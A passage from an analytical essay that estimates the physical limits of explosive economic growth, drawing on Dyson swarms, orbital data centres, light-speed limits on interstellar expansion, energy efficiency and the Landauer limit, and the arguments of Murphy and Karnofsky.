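If only a tenth of the energy lifted rock, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, and the rest became heat on the planet, every time estimate would be nine times longer. Some of that heat could instead be released in orbit, where their design refines the material.

The objection seriously undermines the 31-year figure, and it matters for slower growth too. A swarm growing by 30 percent a year would have to add almost a quarter of its final mass in its last year. If all its material came from Mercury and machines there could tolerate 1,000 K, launches would reach their maximum rate when the swarm was collecting about 1.3 percent of the Sun's output. Growth at 30 percent would have completed the swarm about 16 years after that point, but finishing it at the maximum launch rate would take another 280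 years.

Builders could get around this by mining asteroids, which have weak gravity and can radiate much more heat because they are spread out. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4×10^21 kg, a little more than half that of the film at Mercury's distance. Sunlight there is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, but collectors made in the belt might use the pressure of sunlight to sail inward. thequantummilkman also suggests throwing rock a few hundred metres up and having a passing spacecraft catch it. Most of the heat would then end up in the spacecraft, which could shed it away from the planet.

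### The first factory

A swarm needs a starting set of machines, often called an industrial seed, that can mine local material and make more of themselves. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a seed sent to the Moon, Mercury, Mars or the asteroid belt, consisting of a power station, a materials plant, workshops and a transport system. After about 50 doublings, it grows to 10^19 tonnes of structures and machinery and 3×10^24 W of electric power, just under 1 percent of the Sun's output. Halving those figures 50 times gives a starting size of about 9,000 tonnes and 2.7 GW.

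Launching a nine-thousand-tonne seed into orbit around Earth would cost about $13 billion at the roughly $1,500 per kilogram that Forethought gives as the present cost of launch, and sending it farther would cost more. Building a seed that can make all of its own parts would be harder. If it made 99 percent of its own mass and imported the rest, such as chips and precision bearings, the imports would add up to 10^17 tonnes by the fiftieth doubling, more than rockets from Earth could ever carry. A few components that the seed can't make could therefore limit a swarm more than a shortage of sunlight or rock would.

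Smith, a physics undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, thought Mars was a better place to start than Mercury. Entering orbit around Mercury takes a speed change of 12.58 km/s, compared with 2.83 km/s at Mars. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo left for Mercury in October 2018 on a planned seven-year trip with nine planetary flybys, while a NASA orbiter reached Mars in seven months. But launch windows to Mars open only every 2.1 years, compared with about three times a year for Mercury.

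Smith's swarm would have 5.5 billion satellites around Mars and supply about 18 TW within fifty years. That is roughly what the world uses today, and 44 doublings short of the Sun's output. For a full swarm, Mercury has the stronger case. Only the seed has to make the difficult trip, whereas weak sunlight would hold back every collector at Mars for as long as it worked. (Smith calculated that a collector at Mars needs 23 times the area of one at Mercury. The true figure is about 15, because he used 1.88, the length of the Martian year in Earth years, as the planet's distance from the Sun.)

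Journeys between orbits take months, which adds to the delay in the growth formula. A trip from the asteroid belt to Mercury's distance from the Sun would take about a year on the most fuel-efficient path. That delay would reduce each collector's value to the expansion by about a quarter at 30 percent annual growth, and by two thirds at Armstrong and Sandberg's rate of 1.1 per year.

The seed would have to leave early to prevent a pause in growth. At 30 percent annual growth, energy use would by year 22 reach the 6 PW available from solar panels on Earth's land. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, power capacity on Mercury would take about 16 years to grow from 3 GW to 6 PW. Machines would therefore have to be running on Mercury by year 6, when the economy would be only about five times its present size.

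### Plans for orbit and what is there now

Companies have begun moving a small part of industry into space. An orbital data centre is a satellite that carries AI chips, runs them on sunlight and sends the results to the ground. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million of these satellites. SpaceX called the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

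On 25 November, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan to launch a million orbital data centres. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite, until 2038 to launch half of them and until 2040 to finish (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Each will be 70 to 75 metres in size (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Even if every satellite were a 75-metre square covered with solar cells, together they would intercept less than 8 TW of sunlight, about 45 doublings short of the Sun's output.

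Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects a much faster schedule. In February he predicted that within five years, SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity every year than the total on Earth (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). He said this would take about 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX's record, set in 2025, is 165.

Amazon, which is building a rival to SpaceX's internet satellites, told the FCC that the constellation would take "centuries" to deploy, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). That is about right at the 2025 launch rate, since a million satellites at 26 per rocket would take 38,500 launches, or 233 years. At 10,000 launches a year, deployment would take about four years. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how often SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, can fly.

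Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, carrying 26 internet satellites. SpaceX still had to show that it could recover and refly both stages, which it hoped to do rapidly by 2027 (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). The next flight, in November, also reached orbit and released 26 satellites, but a booster problem prevented the planned recovery of both stages (EconoTimes, *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*, 2026).

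The computers in orbit so far are experiments. In November 2025, SpaceX launched a test satellite with an AI server for the start-up Starcloud. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips. It can run them for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down, according to *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

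Forethought nevertheless found cooling less of an obstacle than people often assume. It put radiators at 2 to 5 percent of the cost of an orbital data centre, assuming that designs that worked as prototypes also work at full size. Launch is the main expense. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. Including launch, solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and less than every present source on Earth at about $50. Being unable to replace broken chips adds to the cost. If 9 percent of them failed each year, operators would have to launch nearly 40 percent more supporting equipment over five years.

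Forethought concluded that orbital data centres probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 but could account for much of the new capacity companies build in the 2030s. That assumes AI does not transform the economy first. If it did, the move to orbit might come later, because a rapidly growing economy might burn Earth's oil and gas before building in space.

Even Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year would be far too small to sustain explosive growth. If each launch carried 100 tonnes of the lightweight radiators that Forethought describes, a year's cargo could cool machines using 170 to 360 GW. Increasing today's energy use by 30 percent would require adding 5,700 GW in the first year. Cheap rockets could deliver the first industrial equipment, but the swarm would have to be built from material already in space.

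### What would happen to daylight

A swarm inside Earth's orbit would block its sunlight. If the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun, capturing 1 percent of its output would dim daylight on Earth by 1 percent. At 30 percent growth, complete darkness would follow less than 18 years later. The swarm would emit infrared radiation carrying all the energy it had used, and about 174 PW of that radiation would still reach Earth. This would keep the planet from freezing, but plants can't grow on infrared.

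Collectors could leave Earth's sunlight unblocked and lose very little energy. At Mercury's distance, the light headed for Earth passes through only about one part in 70,000 of the sphere around the Sun. Collectors could turn edge-on as they crossed that region, so the gap would follow Earth around its orbit.

With the gap, Earth would receive infrared from the swarm as well as its normal sunlight. An otherwise complete swarm would double the total energy reaching Earth. By the simple radiation formula, this would warm the surface by more than 50 K before feedbacks. To keep Earth habitable, the swarm would also have to direct its waste heat elsewhere, for instance above and below the plane in which the planets orbit.

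Placing the swarm just outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would take more than six times as much film. The collectors would also have to radiate heat only outward. If they radiated equally from both sides, they would surround Earth with surfaces at about 120 °C.

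## Beyond the Sun: why the speed of light ends exponential growth

An economy that used all the Sun's light after 117 years of 30 percent annual growth would need twice as much energy 2.6 years later. The nearest stars are more than four light years away, so ships that left when the Sun's light ran short would arrive too late even at the speed of light. Growth at this pace would stop because travel takes time, with almost all the galaxy's energy still unused.

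### Three divided by the years of travel

Suppose ships leave the Sun in every direction at speed v. After t years they have reached everything within a distance vt, which is a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

If stars are spread evenly, their number rises in proportion to the volume. Differentiating V and dividing the result by V gives the continuous growth rate:

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t

Faster ships reach more stars, but the percentage growth rate after a given number of years does not depend on their speed. Annual growth falls below 30 percent after about 11 years, below 3 percent after about 100 and below 1 percent after about 300.

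Ships have to travel 26 percent farther each time the volume of the sphere doubles. Ten years after departure, that takes 2.6 years, about as long as an economy growing by 30 percent a year takes to double. After a century, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a thousand years it takes 260.

Even this rule overstates growth in the long run. The Milky Way's disc of stars is only about 1,000 light years thick, so after some 500 years a light-speed frontier would reach few new stars above or below it. The frontier could then spread only sideways, and the growth rate would fall towards 2/t.

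Long-range projections often ignore travel time. Murphy's post on Do the Math allowed 1,100 years for growth of 2.3 percent a year to use up the galaxy's light, but even light-speed ships could keep up with that growth for at most 650 years. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) estimates 5,000 years to reach galactic scale, then calls that figure almost certainly wrong because the ships would have to travel faster than light.

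Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, compared 8,200 years of 2 percent growth with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He noted that nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time. Nobody could cross it either, so most of the atoms he counted would be out of reach. He also estimated that 100 percent annual growth could last at most about 250 years. At that rate, an economy that had just begun using all the Sun's light would need the light of 21 Suns by the time its ships reached Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

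### Which stars the ships would reach

The table follows ships that leave at the speed of light in the year the economy first uses all the Sun's output. It assumes that a complete Dyson swarm appears around each star the moment a ship arrives.

| Years after departure | Stars just reached | Light within reach, in Suns | Light needed at 30 percent growth, in Suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Alpha Centauri | 3 | 3.2 |
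| 8.6 | Sirius | 28 | 9.5 |
| 11.5 | Procyon | 36 | 20 |
| 16.7 | Altair | 48 | 80 |
| 25 | Vega and Fomalhaut | about 110 | 710 |
| 100 | some 12,600 stars in all | about 5,000 | 2.5×10^11 |

Growth would stall for the first four years and again before the economy reached Sirius. Sirius is 25 times as bright as the Sun, so reaching it would put energy supply well ahead of the economy's needs for a while. After about 14 years, those needs would permanently exceed supply.

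The last row uses averages. The Sun's neighbourhood has roughly 0.003 stars per cubic light year, which gives 12,600 within 100 light years. Most are much dimmer than the Sun. Of the dozen or so within ten light years, only Sirius and the larger star of Alpha Centauri are brighter, and Proxima Centauri, the closest, gives off less than a five-hundredth as much light as the Sun. Across the galaxy, the average star emits perhaps two fifths as much as the Sun. After a century, the economy would need 2.5×10^11 Suns, which is about the number of stars in the Milky Way.

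Swarms would take time to build. On Armstrong and Sandberg's optimistic schedule of 36 years, the swarm at Alpha Centauri would be finished 40 years after the ships left the Sun. By then, the economy would need the power output of 40,000 Suns.

Setting out for other stars earlier would not prolong growth by much. If light-speed ships left today, they would have reached about 20,000 stars by the time the economy had used up the Sun's output in year 117. That would allow only about 40 more years of growth at 30 percent a year.

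Investors would also have little reason to send ships early. A round trip to Alpha Centauri at the speed of light takes nearly nine years, during which an investment at home would grow almost tenfold. To compete, a ship would have to return almost ten times its cost, even if construction took no time. Some countries might send one anyway to claim territory, but most investors would wait until growth at home had slowed.

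Growth of 3 percent a year is much easier to sustain. Once the economy was using all of the Sun's output, ships travelling at the speed of light could reach new stars fast enough to sustain that growth for roughly 440 years, apart from a pause before the first arrivals. Ships travelling at a tenth of that speed would fall behind after about 120 years.

A few machines arriving at an untouched star would have as much room to expand as the first machines on Mercury, and could still double every year for decades. But such settlements would be too few, and too small at first, to keep the total growing by 30 percent.

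### Population growth and the light cage

The argument is at least fifty years old. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the astrophysicist von Hoerner (1975) asked whether settling other planets could relieve overcrowding on Earth. He credited the light-speed limit on growth to a private remark by Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien radio signals.

Von Hoerner imagined a civilisation with perfect technology whose population grows by 2 percent a year. It settles new planets only as fast as it needs them, so the volume it occupies also grows by 2 percent a year. If that volume is a sphere, its edge has to move faster as it gets larger to sustain this growth. The edge reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3/0.02, or 150 light years. He calculated that the civilisation would fill the 30,000 habitable planets inside that sphere in only 500 years, after which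 it would have to limit its population anyway.

He mistakenly used the sphere's volume in cubic parsecs, 500,000, as its number of stars (a parsec is 3.26 light years). At the density he assumed, the sphere would hold about 31,000 stars and 1,900 habitable planets, and the civilisation would fill them in about 380 years. The mistake changes the answer by only 120 years because the time depends on the logarithm of the number of planets, as with every ceiling.

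At 30 percent growth, the same method gives a radius of 11.4 light years, which contains about 19 stars.

Von Hoerner's geometric argument has held up better than his population forecasts for Earth. His extrapolation of the population data reached infinity in 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, pointed out that his method implied about 25 billion people by the time they wrote, when there were 7.5 billion. Because growth had slowed, they put the limit on interstellar settlement much further in the future. Their correction is based on human population growth, and an economy of machines need not grow at the same rate.

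In 2002 McInnes named the sphere at which expansion would have to exceed the speed of light the "light cage". According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), he calculated that growth of 1 percent a year would reach the cage, at a radius of 300 light years, after 8,000 years. It would take that long because he started with a sphere the size of Earth and let its volume grow by 1 percent a year. The sphere would not reach another star for the first 6,800 years. Slower ships would make the cage much smaller, but growth would reach it only slightly sooner.

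McInnes expected a civilisation that reached the speed-of-light limit on expansion either to collapse or to agree to stop growing. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) recounts this argument and disputes it. The volume within reach grows with the cube of travel time, so after a thousand years it would still be growing by 0.3 percent a year. A civilisation could avoid both outcomes if growth in its population and energy use slowed to match.

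### Six hours of the Sun's output

A civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have enough energy to travel far beyond the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg designed their swarm to power the launch of a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local material to build other machinery and copies of itself.

The replicator's assumed weight of 30 grams is a guess based on nature, since an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Electromagnetic guns near the Sun would launch the probes, so the probes would need fuel only to slow down at their destination. That fuel still makes up nearly all the weight of the heavier designs.

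| Rocket for slowing down | Launch weight | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 1 kg | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

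The last column is based on a swarm that is one-third efficient, as before, and guns that waste half of its power. It also includes spare probes. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would hit with the energy of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg planned for 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

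The assumption that matters most is the replicator's 30-gram mass. An earlier design that relied on much more conventional technology weighed 500 tonnes. With that payload, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output rather than a few hours of it, though that is still a short time compared with the journeys.

Armstrong and Sandberg showed that known physics allows such probes, but they did not show how long it would take to invent them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a study that would specify how many AI workers there are and how capable they are, then estimate how long they would need to develop a self-replicating interstellar probe. It says almost nobody is working on this. Faster invention could let expansion begin sooner, but the speed of light would still limit how quickly the probes could travel.

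### The reachable universe

The accelerating expansion of space limits how far any ship can ever get. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between grows too quickly. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021), a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, calls everything inside that distance the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Those galaxies are less than 5 percent of the ones astronomers can in principle observe.

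If a civilisation travels at a constant speed, the distance it can reach is proportional to that speed, and the volume is proportional to the speed cubed. At 10 percent of light speed, it could reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at light speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, launched at half the speed of light, would travel about 4 billion light years, whereas Ord's rule gives 8.2 billion. They fall short because they coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object. To keep a constant speed, a ship would have to fire its engines again or break the trip into stages.

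If distance were no obstacle, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would, according to the saturation formula, use the light of 10^22 Suns about 310 years from today. But by then, ships that left the Sun at light speed in year 117 would have reached roughly 90,000 stars. Ord calculated that reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, and reaching 99 percent of them would take 100 billion. Growing from one star to half of 10^22 stars in 30 billion years is an average growth rate of less than two ten-millionths of a percent a year.

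A civilisation would have no need to hurry, because each year of delay puts only about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable total. Ord found that waiting a million years would lose 0.02 percent. He argued that a civilisation should accept even a long delay if it made the ships slightly faster or the launch slightly safer. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

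A civilisation on this scale could hardly be a single economy. Ships that travelled more than 8.2 billion light years could never return or send a message home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if a civilisation expands at more than 26 percent of light speed, it will be unable to signal its home galaxy from most of the volume it finally occupies. Trade would become difficult at much shorter distances. An order to a supplier 11 light years away would take 22 years to fill even at light speed, long enough for an economy growing by 30 percent a year to become 320 times larger.

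### Ways around the limit

Some parts of the galaxy are much more crowded than the Sun's neighbourhood. If the Sun had a thousand times as many stars around it, all as bright as the Sun, an economy growing 30 percent a year could continue to grow at that rate for about 56 years after it was using all of the Sun's light. With a million times as many, it could continue for 87 years. The nearest places that crowded are thousands of light years away, so an economy that started here would reach them far too late to keep growing at that rate.

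An economy could also get more energy out of each star. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. If an economy already using all the Sun's output could feed the whole Sun into a black hole, it would have enough energy for 100 more years of 30 percent growth. Converting every gram of the Sun to energy would add only 11 years.

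Waste heat would stop the growth long before then. At the end of those 100 years, the economy would be using over 200 billion times the Sun's output. To shed that much heat at 27 °C, it would need a spherical radiating surface 13 light years in radius. If the surface were made of film weighing 100 grams per square metre, it would weigh more than 9,000 Suns. A surface radiating at 1,000 °C could be smaller, but it would still weigh almost 30 Suns.

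Ord also mentions dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe and makes up 69 percent of the energy within reach. No one knows how to extract it, but if someone could, it would dwarf every other source because its total grows as space expands. Ord's limits also assume that dark energy stays constant, as in the standard model of cosmology. If it weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no final limit on how many galaxies ships could reach. The journeys would still take billions of years, and Ord expects that the ships would eventually run into other civilisations.

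In *Re: accept no limits*, a mailing-list post from 2002 or earlier, Sandberg argued that nothing can keep growing faster than the cube of time. He listed three exceptions: expanding faster than light, linking distant regions through wormholes (shortcuts through space), or storing more information in a region than physics is thought to allow. None is known to be possible, though he thought wormholes might be the least unlikely.

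Ships that could travel faster than light would not restore exponential growth if they had a top speed, because the 3/t rule holds at any fixed speed. At a thousand times the speed of light, they could cross the galaxy in about a century, but by then growth of 30 percent a year would require all of the galaxy's stars. To sustain that growth indefinitely, the ships would have to get about 9 percent faster every year.

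## Whether output can keep growing when energy use cannot

Most of the dates given so far are based on the assumption that energy use grows as fast as output. Explosive growth could last longer if the economy kept getting more value from each joule, and how much longer depends on how large those gains could be.

### Adding output per joule to the formula

Gross world product equals energy use multiplied by output per joule. If output per joule eventually rises to G times its present level, the saturation formula becomes

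T = [ln(C/E) + ln(G)] / ln(1 + g)

where g is now the growth rate of output. The effect is the same as raising the energy ceiling, so each tenfold gain adds 8.8 years at 30 percent growth and 78 years at 3 percent. To grow by 30 percent a year for a century after energy use had levelled off, an economy would need a gain of about 2.5×10^11. A century of 3 percent growth would need only a 19-fold gain.

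Gains in output per joule would probably come gradually. If output grows by a fraction g each year and output per joule by a fraction e, energy use grows by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + e) a year. With output growing by 30 percent and output per joule by 2 percent, energy use grows by 27.5 percent a year and takes 38 years instead of 35 to match the sunlight that reaches Earth. The table shows other rates of improvement, with output still growing by 30 percent a year.

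| Yearly improvement in output per joule | Years to Earth's sunlight | Total gain by then | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | none | 117 |
| 1 percent | 36 | 1.4-fold | 121 |
| 2 percent | 38 | 2.1-fold | 126 |
| 8.8 percent | 51 | 75-fold | 172 |
| 15 percent | 74 | 33,000-fold | 250 |

Once energy use stopped growing, output could grow only as fast as output per joule. If output per joule rose 2 percent a year, output growth would drop from 30 percent a year to 2 percent.

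### How fast output per joule has risen

A 2 percent annual fall in energy use per unit of output is near the top of the recent range. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) gives an average fall of about 2 percent a year between 2010 and 2019 and 1.3 percent since then, with about 1 percent in 2024 and an estimated 1.8 percent in 2025. Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, part of a progress report on the United Nations' energy goals, gives 1.2 percent a year for 1990 to 2010. The world now uses about 30 percent less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), which works out to a fall of 1.4 percent a year.

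Economic output has not always grown faster than energy use. The physicist Tom Murphy noted in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) that the two grew at about the same rate in the first half of the twentieth century.

For an economy growing by 30 percent a year, it hardly matters whether output per unit of energy rises by 1 or 2 percent a year. These improvements would matter more if explosive growth sped them up. The table's 8.8 percent row assumes that energy use keeps growing about two thirds as fast as output, as it has over the past 75 years. It is unclear from history whether improvements depend on time or on economic growth, because both have happened together. Large numbers of AI researchers would presumably find improvements faster than people do, but a 75-fold gain in 51 years is a lot to expect when the gain over the past 75 years was 2.3-fold.

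Output per joule might even fall at first. Binder's fast-growing economy consists mostly of heavy industry, which uses much more energy per dollar than shops and offices do. Energy efficiency has also improved most slowly in industry lately. According to the IEA, industry's energy use per unit of output has fallen by less than 0.5 percent a year since 2019, compared with almost 2 percent a year in the previous decade. If the move to heavy industry halved output per joule, the economy would reach every energy ceiling 2.6 years sooner.

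### Metals and lamps

Some industries have little room to improve their energy efficiency. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least 7 megajoules per kilogram of iron, whatever the furnace design. Modern plants use roughly twice that. Aluminium smelters use about 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, and the minimum is about 6.

Recycling metal takes much less energy than making it from ore, about a twentieth as much for aluminium, but a fast-growing economy has little scrap to recycle. If metal goods last ten years and production grows by 30 percent a year, worn-out goods can supply only 7 percent of the metal that factories need. Recycling would help more once growth had slowed. Even then, collecting scattered material takes energy, and *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that in some cases the amount needed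 could be arbitrarily large.

Lighting has improved far more than smelting, but it is approaching its limit too. *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), a blog post about Murphy's later work, says efficiency rose about 1,000-fold over 500 years as people went from candles to LEDs. LEDs are already about 30 percent efficient, so they can improve only threefold.

### The Landauer limit

Computing has much more room. Its best-known physical limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. A bit of computer memory can hold either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disordered to compensate, and they do so by absorbing heat of at least

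E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 3×10^−21 joules per bit erased. The minimum rises in proportion to temperature, so computers in a Dyson swarm that ran at 360 °C to save on radiators would need at least twice that much energy per bit.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compared present AI chips with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards at least 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which makes the minimum about 3×10^−20 joules per operation. Present chips use about 10^−13 joules, roughly three million times as much. The energy efficiency of current kinds of chips could improve about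 200-fold, and going further would take a new technology.

No practical chip would reach the Landauer limit, because a computer can approach it only by running very slowly. But the limit applies only to computations that discard information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run each calculation backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

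### How much further AI could go

Better software could bring larger gains than better chips. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and guessed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, matching the brain would make training 10^5 times as efficient. They thought better training data and better algorithms could add another factor of 10^4 to 10^12. Their central estimate for the total gain was a factor of 10^13.

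They assumed that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times what the economy now uses. That would be 57 PW, nearly three times what Binder's panels could deliver from all the planet's land and oceans. Using the Sun's whole output would multiply the supply by another billion. Rounding each step to a power of ten, they concluded that AI's effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, could grow by a factor of 10^24 on Earth's energy and 10^33 on the Sun's.

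Only the gains in chips and software would raise output per joule. The table shows how much growth each gain could support if the economy produced nothing else and the value of its output rose in proportion to the quantity.

| Product | Possible gain per joule | Extra years at 30 percent | Extra years at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron or aluminium | 2 | 2.6 | 23 |
| Light | 3 | 4 | 37 |
| Computing, with chips of the current kind | 200 | 20 | 179 |
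| Computing, at the Landauer limit | 3×10^6 | 57 | 505 |
| AI, from software alone | 10^13 | 114 | 1,013 |

The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. It ranges from 10^9 to 10^17, enough for 79 to 149 years of growth at 30 percent. It also concerns the resources needed to train a model, whereas an economy full of AI workers would use much of its energy running them. Davidson and colleagues called the work a rough research note and said they were less confident than usual in its conclusions.

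AI companies might use up these gains well before energy runs short. According to *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), the computing power needed for a fixed level of AI ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. At that pace, a 10^13-fold gain would take 27 years, while energy use would take 35 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth. So far, companies have mostly used greater efficiency to run more AI, and data centres' electricity use has kept rising.

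More efficient computers also could not raise output per joule much in an economy that kept producing today's mix of goods. Data centres use so little of the world's electricity that the saving would be tiny even if computing took no energy. Output per joule could rise a millionfold only if nearly everything of value came from computing or other products that use very little energy.

### Why Murphy thinks growth would stop

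Murphy argues that an economy with a fixed energy supply must eventually stop growing altogether. He set out the case in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* and, as a dinner conversation between a physicist and an economist, in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*. It rests on four claims:

- Energy use will stop growing within a century or two, since waste heat would otherwise make Earth unliveable.
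- Efficiency can't improve without limit. Perhaps a factor of two remains, and the usual pace is about 1 percent a year.
- Activities that use little energy can't replace the rest of the economy, because people will always need food and manufactured goods.
- Energy can't become almost free. It will settle at some share of the economy, say 5 percent, and because its supply is fixed, the other 95 percent can't grow either.

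Explosive growth makes it easy to see the worry about energy staying cheap as output grows. Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of spending today, and its supply and price stay fixed while output grows by 30 percent a year. After 76 years, the average person could afford to buy the world's entire energy supply.

That would never happen, because other people would want energy too and would bid up the price. But the higher price wouldn't end growth. If people produced twice as much of everything else and the price of energy doubled relative to other goods, energy would still take 5 percent of spending. Murphy's last claim therefore doesn't follow. Even if energy's share stays fixed, output of everything else can grow for as long as people find ways to make more valuable things with the same energy.

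The argument that limited energy would hold back output is stronger if energy's share of spending rises. Growth in total output is roughly an average of the growth in its parts, weighted by what people spend on each. If energy use stayed flat and everything else grew by 30 percent a year, total output would grow by 28.5 percent with energy at 5 percent of spending, 15 percent with energy at half, and 3 percent with energy at nine tenths. This is the cheese sandwich problem again, with energy in place of the person assembling the sandwich. How much the energy limit would slow growth depends on how easily people could switch to things that need less energy.

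*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) finds no fundamental reason why output couldn't grow without an increase in energy use, but little sign of this happening worldwide. However, energy supply was able to grow throughout the period studied, so the historical evidence doesn't settle how well the economy could do if energy supply couldn't grow.

*Long-run global economic growth* takes a stricter view than Murphy's. It argues that a constant links the world's wealth to its rate of energy use, so power capacity must keep growing just to hold GDP at its present level. That is hard to reconcile with 2009 and 2020, when energy use fell but the world still produced nearly as much as the year before.

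### Karnofsky's perfect year

The usual reply to Murphy is that value needn't be physical. A poet's work might improve and sell for more every year without using more energy. The same could be true of films, drug designs and virtual worlds.

Readers gave Karnofsky this reply after he wrote that 8,200 more years of 2 percent growth would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he accepted that this was conceivable and tried to work out what it would involve.

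He imagined an experience that people valued at $10^85, or 10^71 times the world's current annual output. One person having it would make the economy large enough, even though a human body contains only about 10^28 atoms. But anyone who valued the experience that highly and was indifferent to risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Even if one person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, they would probably all die.

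Karnofsky then tried to set an upper bound on how good a human life could be. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth a year of world output, which he thought implausibly high, and imagined a "perfect year" in which every second was that good. A perfect year would be worth about 3×10^7 times present annual world output. (Karnofsky wrote 3×10^8, but a year has about 3×10^7 seconds.) If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, their combined value would be what world output would reach after about 9,000 years of growth at 2 percent a year, or 680 years at 30 percent.

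Karnofsky's bound also applies to an economy whose energy supply is fixed. A perfect year would be worth about 2.6×10^17 times the average person's share of present output. If the world used no more energy than it does today, output could grow by 30 percent a year for about 150 years before everyone now alive had a perfect year. Murphy's factor of two would allow 2.6 years of such growth. Even on Karnofsky's extravagant assumption, growth that also used the Sun's whole energy output would end after about 270 years.

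Karnofsky thought that people who understood what makes experiences valuable would probably rearrange matter to produce as much of that value as possible. They would then probably approach the limit fairly quickly, rather than improve things by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. He didn't claim to have proved that growth must stop. He also pointed out that growth has run at today's rate for only a couple of centuries, which is a weak reason to expect it to last another ten thousand years.

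The calculation depends on his assumption that growth is "really real", meaning that 2 percent growth gives people 2 percent more of whatever is valuable. Official statistics don't measure that.

### GDP as an index

Statisticians calculate growth in real (inflation-adjusted) GDP by weighting each good's growth by its share of spending. If energy accounts for 5 percent of spending and its supply grows by 30 percent while everything else stays the same, GDP grows by only 1.5 percent. If that share held, energy use could reach the planet's limits without explosive GDP growth.

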